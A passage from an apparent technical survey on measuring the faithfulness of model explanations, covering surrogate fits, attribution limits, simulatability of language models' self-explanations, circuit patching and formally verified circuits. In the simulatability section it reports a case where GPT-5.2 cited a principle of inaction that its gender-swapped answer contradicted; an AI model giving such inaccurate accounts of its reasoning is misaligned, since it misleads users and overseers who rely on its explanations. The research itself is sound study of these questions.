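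where $f(m)$ is the model's output under mask $m$, $\hat f(m)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output. This is the same kind of score as the gain above, with squared error in place of the error rate and "always guess the average" as the baseline. (Infidelity is also a squared prediction error, but it has no baseline.)

Suppose we explain the toy classifier $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee x_3$ on the input $(1,1,1,1)$, with masked features set to 0 and each feature masked half the time. The best linear surrogate is $0.25x_1+0.25x_2+0.75x_3$, with an $R^2$ of 0.73. The fit is imperfect because the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ and $x_3$, which a linear surrogate can't represent. Adding the products of pairs of features raises $R^2$ to 0.93, and adding $x_1x_2x_3$ as well makes the surrogate exact.

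*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear surrogate to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to its answer. It removes random sets of sentences and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then converts each probability $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is easier to predict with a sum because it isn't confined between 0 and 1. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, so there were about $3\times10^{29}$ ways to remove some of them, and ContextCite used 32.

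A formula with 98 weights can usually match the results of 32 runs exactly, so a good fit to those runs would be no evidence that it predicts the model's output on other inputs. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often the case for news summaries and answers to questions.

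ContextCite evaluated its surrogate by the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on new removals. On three datasets and two small language models, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity. However, rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so a surrogate that predicted half the actual effect of every removal could still get a perfect score.

### Interactions among hundreds of features

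In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" makes the sentence negative. Masking both "never" and "fails" would probably leave it positive, but a linear surrogate that gives each word its own weight predicts that masking both makes the sentence more negative than masking either one. The surrogate needs a term for the pair to predict this effect correctly. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about $8\times10^{12}$ sets of five, so a tester can't try every possible term.

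SPEX, a method from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, finds the important sets without listing them all. It writes the model's output as

$$f(m)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|T\cap m|}F(T),$$

where $m$ is now the set of masked features and $T$ runs over all sets of features. Each term changes sign whenever one more feature in $T$ is masked. Any function of $n$ features that are on or off can be written this way with $2^n$ coefficients $F(T)$. SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero.

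1. SPEX chooses its masks in families. Within a family, the coefficients collapse into a small number of sums (256 in the main experiments).
2. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks changes the sum's sign in a pattern that depends on which features are in $T$.
3. SPEX reads the set from this pattern with an algorithm that engineers use to correct errors in digital messages.
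4. It subtracts the coefficient it has found from the other sums, which may expose more, and repeats.

Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 random masks per input. LIME is the linear method in this comparison.

| Task and model | Features | Queries per input | $R^2$ of SPEX | $R^2$ of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
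| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3.2 3B | 128–255 words | 31,000–35,000 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3.2 3B | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama 3.2 3B | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For the longest reviews, the surrogate used only about 82 terms on average, far fewer than the number of words. That is impressive compression, but DistilBERT is a small classifier. For the 3-billion-parameter language model, the surrogate left a third or more of the variation unexplained. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also criticises the small number of datasets.

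SPEX scored a perfect 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but this is weak evidence that it can predict the model's output on unseen inputs. An 11-word review has only 2,048 possible masks, and SPEX had a budget of about 16,000 queries for it, so few of the test masks can have been new.

If each word of a 1,000-word review is masked with probability one half, nearly every test mask hides between 450 and 550 words. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model's response when about half the words are missing, but not whether it does so when only three are removed, which readers are more likely to wonder about. The tester can measure that with a separate test set in which only a few words are masked.

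At a tenth of a cent per query, an explanation that takes 43,000 queries costs $43. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. For example, if a set of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. On samples from two tasks, over 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from an important set were also important.

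Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are good at learning functions with this structure. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on random masks, converts them into the same kind of sum that SPEX uses, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. On four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs for 1,000 test masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate.

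The trees do badly when an interaction comes without smaller ones. For example, if the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present, neither word has any effect on average, so a tree has no reason to split on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations. But it would be detectable, because the surrogate's $R^2$ on the fresh masks would be low. The hardness results for finding the smallest rationale are also less of an obstacle here, because even if the search is a heuristic with no guarantee, the score on fresh masks is still a fair estimate of how well its result predicts the model.

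### Attributions that fail to predict

SHAP, the method based on Shapley values, did far worse than LIME in Kang and colleagues' tests. On reviews of 128 to 255 words its $R^2$ was −3.94, so its squared error was almost five times that of always guessing the average. The test doesn't favour SHAP, which gives most weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the features. A more basic problem is that Shapley values divide up the output the model gave, which may be of little use for predicting its outputs on other inputs.

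*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for all attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Shapley values have both properties.

An example with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose an applicant's income is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and the reference value is the average score.

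| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 |
| High | 9 | 0 |

Models A and B both have an average score of 5 and give an applicant with a medium income a 6. Completeness therefore requires the attribution for income to be 1 in both. But a high income would raise the applicant's score by 3 in model A and lower it by 6 in model B, so someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether earning more would help.

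The theorem extends this to many features. For any attribution value and any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models that respond in those different ways but have the same attribution, so a test that uses only the attribution can't tell them apart better than random guessing. This holds when the model could be any member of a rich class, but if the tester knows the model is linear, for instance, the attribution shows the direction of the effect. A tester who doesn't know the model's form has to check the predictions on fresh inputs.

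### Same explanation, same output

A rationale can also support predictions about other inputs. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph "savannah", other photographs with the same explanation should get the same label. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call this *consistency*. For an explainer $e$ and a data distribution $\mu$, the consistency at an input $x$ is

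$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\big),$$

and the consistency of the explainer is the average of this over $x$. They also define a stricter test that includes every photograph with a zebra, even if its own explanation was "contains a baobab tree". For rationales this is δ-sufficiency averaged over inputs, with the real data as the perturbation distribution.

Suppose 50 photographs in a sample have the explanation "contains a zebra", and the classifier labels 48 of them "savannah" and two "desert". Each "savannah" photograph shares its label with 47 of the other 49, and each "desert" photograph with one of the other 49. Averaging these fractions over all 50 photographs gives an estimated consistency of 0.92. Someone who saw only the explanation and always guessed "savannah" would be right 96% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that one minus the consistency is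 between one and two times the lowest error rate anyone could achieve by guessing the label from the explanation alone.

The estimate depends on seeing the same explanation more than once. To keep the mean squared error below $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

$$n\ \ge\ K\cdot\frac{12}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

inputs, where $K$ is the number of different explanations that the explainer can give. For a typical error of 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and 100 explanations require about 684,000 inputs. In practice far fewer may do. With a decision tree that had 2,048 leaves, and therefore 2,048 explanations, the formula asks for 14 million inputs, but 4,300 were enough to bring the estimate to 0.9 when the true value was 1.

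No sample is large enough to estimate consistency if every explanation is unique. An explainer that highlights every word of a review is perfectly consistent, since only identical reviews share an explanation, but in the experiments its estimated consistency was 0. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can fix this by constructing two explainers that give the same explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. This is a serious limit for explanations written by language models, which rarely produce the same paragraph twice. The tester can group similar explanations, but the result then depends on the grouping. When Dasgupta and colleagues grouped SHAP explanations of an income classifier in five ways, the estimated consistency ranged from 0.11 to 0.95.

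An explanation can also be highly consistent without being useful. If the explainer always wrote "because the model chose savannah" or "because the model chose desert", its consistency would be perfect and easy to estimate. SHAP's true consistency is perfect for a similar reason. SHAP values always add up to the output minus a constant, so anyone can recover the output from their sum. The same values can have a negative $R^2$ on masked inputs, because predicting those outputs takes information that the original output doesn't contain.

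### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Written explanations rarely repeat, so researchers test each one on new questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced *counterfactual simulatability* to do this. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a different question, or says that the explanation isn't enough to tell. *Precision* measures how well these inferences match the model's actual answers. *Generality* measures how widely the explanation applies beyond the original question, because precision alone would favour explanations that apply to almost no other questions.

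The 2023 measure had no baseline, so it couldn't show whether readers learned something from the explanation or would have guessed the same without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) both have the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it. The predictor sees the model's original answer both times, so an explanation that only repeats that answer doesn't help.

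Mayne and colleagues used this design for the largest of these tests. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Eighteen language models answered the questions and explained their answers. A panel of five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answers to related questions, 7,000 in all. In one case, the model under test changed its diagnosis between two patients who differed only in age, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age.

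Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models gave better explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

These are averages, and some explanations were badly wrong. For the proprietary models that Mayne and colleagues list, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8% to 8.8% of cases. For the smallest Qwen model, the figure was 15.1%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

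### Choosing the test questions

An explanation can score well because the test is easy. If the model gives the same answer to 95% of the new questions as to the original, a predictor who always repeats the original answer scores 95%. A predictor who scores 96% with the explanation has therefore gained only one percentage point from it. Reporting the baseline reveals this, but such a high baseline leaves little room to measure any gain. A better test includes enough questions on which the model's answer might change. Mayne and colleagues made sure that the new questions had a mix of correct answers.

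A new question can also differ too much from the original for the explanation to help a reader predict the answer. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which is irrelevant to the original question. Mayne and colleagues therefore chose real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Unlike the concept-level test, which changes one concept at a time, their test can show whether an explanation accounts for two features acting together.

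### What the predictor already knows

A predictor may guess correctly just because the model's behaviour is sensible. The baseline keeps the explanation from getting credit for such guesses, but it also means that an explanation's gain can fall when the model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way of training a model so that its behaviour and its stated rules agree. Training the behaviour to match the rules raised predictors' accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5% even when they didn't see the rules. If predictors who saw the rules were 82% accurate both before and after this training, the gain would fall from 33% to 16%, even though the rules would be just as good a guide to the behaviour as before.

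A low gain can mean that the explanation is false or that it is true but obvious. The predictor's accuracies with and without the explanation help distinguish these cases. If both are 95%, the explanation probably added no new information. If both are 55% on yes-or-no questions, either the explanation contains little information about the model's behaviour or the predictor couldn't use it.

The predictor's skill matters a great deal when the predictor is human. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how the predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted a model's outputs on new texts only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help. This was true even for a linear model, which only adds up a weight for each word. The result doesn't show that the linear model's explanations were false. Surrogate models avoid this problem because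 their predictions are calculated. Reports of a gain from a written explanation should always name the predictor. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors and reached the same conclusions when they varied which predictors they included.

### Good predictions from a false account

An explanation can predict a model's decisions well and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode, but the explanation gives income as the basis. If the two rules lead to the same decision for 95% of real applicants, the explanation predicts 95% of decisions. With a baseline of 70%, its gain is 83%. To expose the error, a tester has to include applicants for whom the two rules lead to different decisions.

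This is a drawback of drawing the test questions from real records, which Mayne and colleagues did to keep them plausible. Combinations of features that are rare in real records are also rare in the test, so an explanation that names a close correlate of the true cause scores almost as well as one that names the cause itself. With invented applicants, income and postcode can be varied independently, but some of the applicants may be unlike any real person. If an explanation is supposed to identify causes, it seems worth testing it on both real and invented records.

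Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The self-explanations predicted the model's behaviour better, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It does show that the explanations contain more than a plausible story that any capable model could have written. But predicting outputs can't show whether an explanation drew on whatever produced the original answer, because the explanation and the model's later answers come from the same network and share its general tendencies. A model that tends to treat age as important, for example, may both write about age and respond to it for that reason alone.

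## Faithfulness as agreement under interventions inside the network

Two programs can compute the toy classifier $(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee x_3$ in different ways, and a tester can tell them apart by changing an intermediate value but not by changing the input. Program A computes $a=x_1\wedge x_2$ and then $a\vee x_3$, while program B computes $b=x_1\vee x_3$ and $c=x_2\vee x_3$ and then $b\wedge c$. Both output 0 on the input $(0,0,0,0)$. Setting $a$ to 1 changes program A's output to 1, but setting $b$ to 1 leaves program B's output at 0 because $c$ is 0.

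A neural network's *activations* are the intermediate values that its components pass on, and *patching* means replacing some of them while the network runs. The usual test of a circuit patches everything outside the circuit and compares the output with the full model's. This is a sufficiency test applied to components instead of input features. The tester can also patch the circuit and leave the rest unpatched, which should destroy the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain.

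The patched components need some replacement value:

- *Zero patching* sets the activation to 0.
- *Mean patching* uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts.
- *Resample patching* uses its activation on a different prompt.

Suppose a component outputs 12 when the first name in a sentence is the answer and 10 when the second one is, and the two cases are equally common. Zero patching removes everything the component contributes. Mean patching replaces its output with 11, which removes the information about which name is the answer but keeps the part that is the same for every prompt. Resample patching replaces the output with 10 or 12, so it may insert the signal for the wrong name.

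### Swapping one variable

Some explanations also name an algorithm and say where the network stores each of its variables. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such a claim is true, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Its main test is the *interchange intervention*. The tester runs the network on a base input $b$, but replaces the activations at the claimed location with those from a source input $s$. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. For one variable $V$, a network $N$, an algorithm $A$ and a set of inputs $X$, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

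$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s\in X}\mathbf 1\big[N(b;\text{location}\leftarrow s)=A(b;V\leftarrow s)\big].$$

Suppose someone claims that program B stores $x_1\wedge x_2$ in its value $b$. The swapped outputs agree with program A's on 176 of the 256 pairs of inputs, or 69%. Swapping $c$ gives the same result, and swapping $b$ and $c$ together lowers the count to 160. So the claim is false, although B's outputs are always right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example of a trained network that was right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but had an accuracy of only 81.25% under interchange interventions.

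The number of tests grows quickly here too. According to the formula in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), swapping $k$ variables at once takes $|X|^{k+1}$ runs. With 1,000 prompts, that is a million runs for one variable and a billion for two. Researchers therefore test a sample, and *PLOT* (2026) defines accuracy as the fraction of *evaluated* pairs that agree. The sampling bounds still apply, so 18,445 random pairs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within 0.01, but not to rule out exceptions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used this kind of test on the language model Alpaca.

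There are also too many possible circuits to test them all. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, which form $2^{156}$ (about $9\times10^{46}$) subsets. Because finding the smallest faithful circuit is also hard in the worst case, researchers use heuristics to find circuits and score them on a sample of prompts.

### How the procedure changes the score

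The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit's score is the margin by which it rates "Mary" above "John", as a percentage of the full model's margin. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%.

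Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, while others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit put the wrong name ahead. Scores rose when they patched individual connections (*edges*) instead of whole components. Scores fell when they used resample patching instead of mean patching, and when they patched at every word position instead of only those that the circuit specifies. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which patched edges at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

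The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI circuit, along with a few prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. They took the wide spread as evidence that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) suggests a less worrying cause for the extreme values: the full model's lead is sometimes close to zero, so dividing by it inflates a small difference. This doesn't explain mismatches on prompts where the model has a clear preference, so the raw differences are worth reporting too.

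A further experiment shows that the correct circuit can depend on the type of patching. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights had been compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. The transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero patching, which destroys the information, but not under resample patching, which leaves it intact. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resample patching, then graded the results against the zero-patching circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of patching for both, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

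A circuit's score therefore needs a stated patching rule, just as δ needs a stated perturbation distribution. It also needs a stated set of prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an IOI circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related problem by certifying that a circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change slightly.

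### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% doesn't say whether the circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is patched out, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
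- *Minimality*: removing any edge matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the tester has added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
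| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (ending a war that began in 1973 in a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass is weak evidence because it only means the test found no significant violation. With few prompts, even a poor circuit could pass the equivalence test, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

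Despite the failures, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. But both contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

Oddly, with a form of resample patching, replacing the entire model's activations reduced performance on these two tasks less than replacing only the circuit's. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore not enough to show that the circuit is good.

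### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not be enough to identify the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations.

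They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 places with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

The figure of 85 overstates the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit with a superfluous neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

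Language models might have fewer explanations than small networks because they perform far more tasks with their components. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell. They acknowledge that they studied toy networks but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

Recent evidence on whether faithful circuits in language models are unique is mixed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B represent whether something is alive. Repeating the circuit search with three random seeds and different examples gave nearly the same circuit each time. The overlap, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits, was between 0.8 and 1. The search is therefore stable, but a method can return the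 same circuit every time even if other circuits would work equally well. To rule that out, a tester has to look for a faithful circuit that shares few edges with the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness in language models as the existence of two faithful circuits with little overlap.

Such pairs are plausible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that when researchers disable an important attention head, backup heads often increase their contribution and compensate. A circuit might then work with either the main head or its backups. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model can use any of these circuits, but a high score is not enough evidence to claim that one of them is *the* mechanism.

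### Proving that a circuit agrees with the model

All these scores come from a finite set of prompts and patches. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to cover whole regions instead. Let $f_G$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit and $\bar C$ everything outside it. Write $f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)$ for the circuit's output on input $z$ when the components outside it have the activations $\alpha$. With a fixed patch $\alpha$, the circuit is *input-robust* over a region $Z$ if

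$$\forall z\in Z:\quad \|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le t,$$

where $t$ is a tolerance. $Z$ usually consists of small boxes around a few images.

A circuit is *patching-robust* if the input stays fixed and the patch can vary. For each reference input $x$,

$$\forall \alpha\in\mathcal H_{\bar C}(Z):\quad \|f_C(x\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(x)\|\le t,$$

where $\mathcal H_{\bar C}(Z)$ contains all the activations that the components outside the circuit can take on inputs from $Z$. This covers every resample patch from the region.

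A verifier normally checks one network, but these definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with both sets of outputs. For input-robustness, the model and the circuit share an input, and the circuit's missing components are fixed at $\alpha$. The verifier then searches for an input on which the outputs differ by more than $t$. For patching-robustness, the model runs on an input $z$ that can vary within the region, while the circuit runs on $x$. Extra connections copy the model's activations into the circuit's missing components.

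As with the scores of two rival classes, bounding the difference directly gives a tighter result than bounding each output separately.

### Four kinds of minimality

To find a small circuit, Hadad and colleagues apply the greedy algorithm to components instead of input features, and the verifier checks whether the remaining circuit is still faithful. One pass over the input features gives a minimal rationale under strict sufficiency, but one pass over the components may not give a minimal circuit.

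They illustrate this with a network of six components whose outputs are combined by XOR:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

Equal components cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ on all four inputs when the tester removes the other components.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
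| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

(For the quasi-minimal case, Hadad and colleagues use $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too. The full network separates the two kinds, because $v_6$ is superfluous.)

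On this network, the greedy algorithm removes only $v_6$ and stops with five components, whatever order it uses, although $\{v_1\}$ alone is faithful. This happens because, as with δ-sufficiency, adding a component to a faithful set can make it unfaithful. For example, $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is not faithful because it outputs $x_2\oplus x_1$.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic when the circuit must agree with the model for every input in $Z$ combined with every patch from a region $Z'$ that contains $Z$. When a component joins the circuit, its activation comes from the actual input instead of a patch. Since that input is also in $Z'$, the smaller circuit already had to agree with the model when the component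 was patched with that activation.

This argument also requires that any mixture of activations from different inputs in $Z'$ be a possible patch. The XOR network violates this condition because $v_2$ and $v_3$ are always equal. If all patches come from a single second input, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful. But with $\{v_1,v_2\}$, $v_2$ comes from the original input and $v_3$ from the second, so they may not cancel. Allowing every mixture would restore monotonicity, but then only circuits that contain all of $v_1$ to $v_5$ would be faithful. The condition is a strong assumption for trained networks, because their neurons often respond to the same features.

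When faithfulness is monotonic, the method that La Malfa and colleagues used to find the smallest rationale also works for circuits. *Blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness, replace counterexamples. The size of the smallest set that contains a component from every blocking set found so far is a lower bound on circuit size. If the verifier proves that this set is faithful, it is the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on single images with a 31-neuron digit classifier, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. It took thousands of verifier calls per image, and in some cases the greedy circuit was as small as the lower bound.

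### Sampled and verified circuits

For the main experiment, Hadad and colleagues used four small vision networks. Three classify digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. They searched for one circuit per group of three images, using zero patching. The "sampled" version of the greedy algorithm compared the circuit with the model only on the three images, while the verified version compared them on all inputs in a box around each image.

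| Network and number of components | Radius | Sampled: size, time | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Verified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| MNIST, 31 neurons | 0.010 | 12.6, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 612 s |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 991 s |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 180 s |

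The verified circuits all stayed faithful, which was guaranteed because the algorithm removes a component only after proving that the circuit stays faithful without it. They were 2% to 26% larger than the sampled circuits. On CIFAR-10, finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

Agreement on three images is poor evidence of agreement everywhere around them. But a circuit fails this test if it differs from the model by more than the tolerance on even one input in the region, and such inputs may be extremely rare. A few hundred random draws from each region would have shown whether they were common, and would have been a fairer test of sampling.

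A circuit can also fail without changing the prediction, because the test for the three classifiers compared the scores for the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for MNIST. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the MNIST circuits to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half its original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits held. At a radius of 0.001, 62% of the sampled TaxiNet circuits held, so their claim that even infinitesimal perturbations break sampled circuits is too strong.

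The radius also affects the result in the other direction. At a radius of 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits held, and the verified ones explained very little because they contained 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average.

In a separate experiment, the patches varied and the inputs stayed fixed.

| Network | Zero patching: size, share that held | Mean patching: size, share that held | Verified: size, time |
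|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

The percentages leave out circuits that the verifier couldn't decide within its time limit, which were 31% of the cases on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MNIST.

On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller than the others despite their stronger guarantee, probably because the verified patches come from images almost identical to the original, with pixels shifted by at most 0.01. A neuron can be essential to the prediction and still have nearly the same activation on all those images, so the circuit can leave it out. When the maximum shift was 0.005, the average circuit size fell to 11.3 neurons. These proofs therefore don't show that the circuit would still work if the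 patches came from an unrelated input, as they usually do in tests on language models.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Their MNIST network has 10,479 weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 small.

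## Faithfulness as support for a proof or an estimate

Knowing how a model works should make it easier to find out how it behaves. For example, a longer version of the toy classifier has 40 binary features in 20 pairs and outputs 1 if both features in any pair are 1. Running it on all $2^{40}$ inputs would take decades. But someone who knows the rule, and can confirm it from the program, can calculate how often the output is 1 when inputs are drawn uniformly. Each pair has a 3/4 chance of not being two 1s, and the pairs are independent, so the answer is $1-0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%.

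This suggests judging an explanation by how much it helps a checker. The checker is a program that takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a conclusion about the model, such as a lower bound on its accuracy. An explanation is better if it makes the conclusion tighter or reduces the computation needed to reach it. Enumeration and sampling serve as benchmarks because neither needs an explanation.

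### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Each number is between 0 and 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Running one model on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

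These models have a single attention head and no feed-forward layers. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. On the input 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 therefore gets about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the rest, so copying still favours 60.

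The first shortcut works because attention adds up a contribution from each position. Suppose the largest number is 60, the last is 20, and the other two are 12 and 35. If we ignore the order of the numbers, which hardly matters to these models, a wrong answer beats 60 only if a sum of the form $F+g(12)+g(35)$ is positive, where $F$ comes from the 60 and the 20. The checker tests one input with two 12s and another with two 35s, which have the sums $F+2g(12)$ and $F+2g(35)$. If both sums are negative, so is their average, which equals the sum for the original input.

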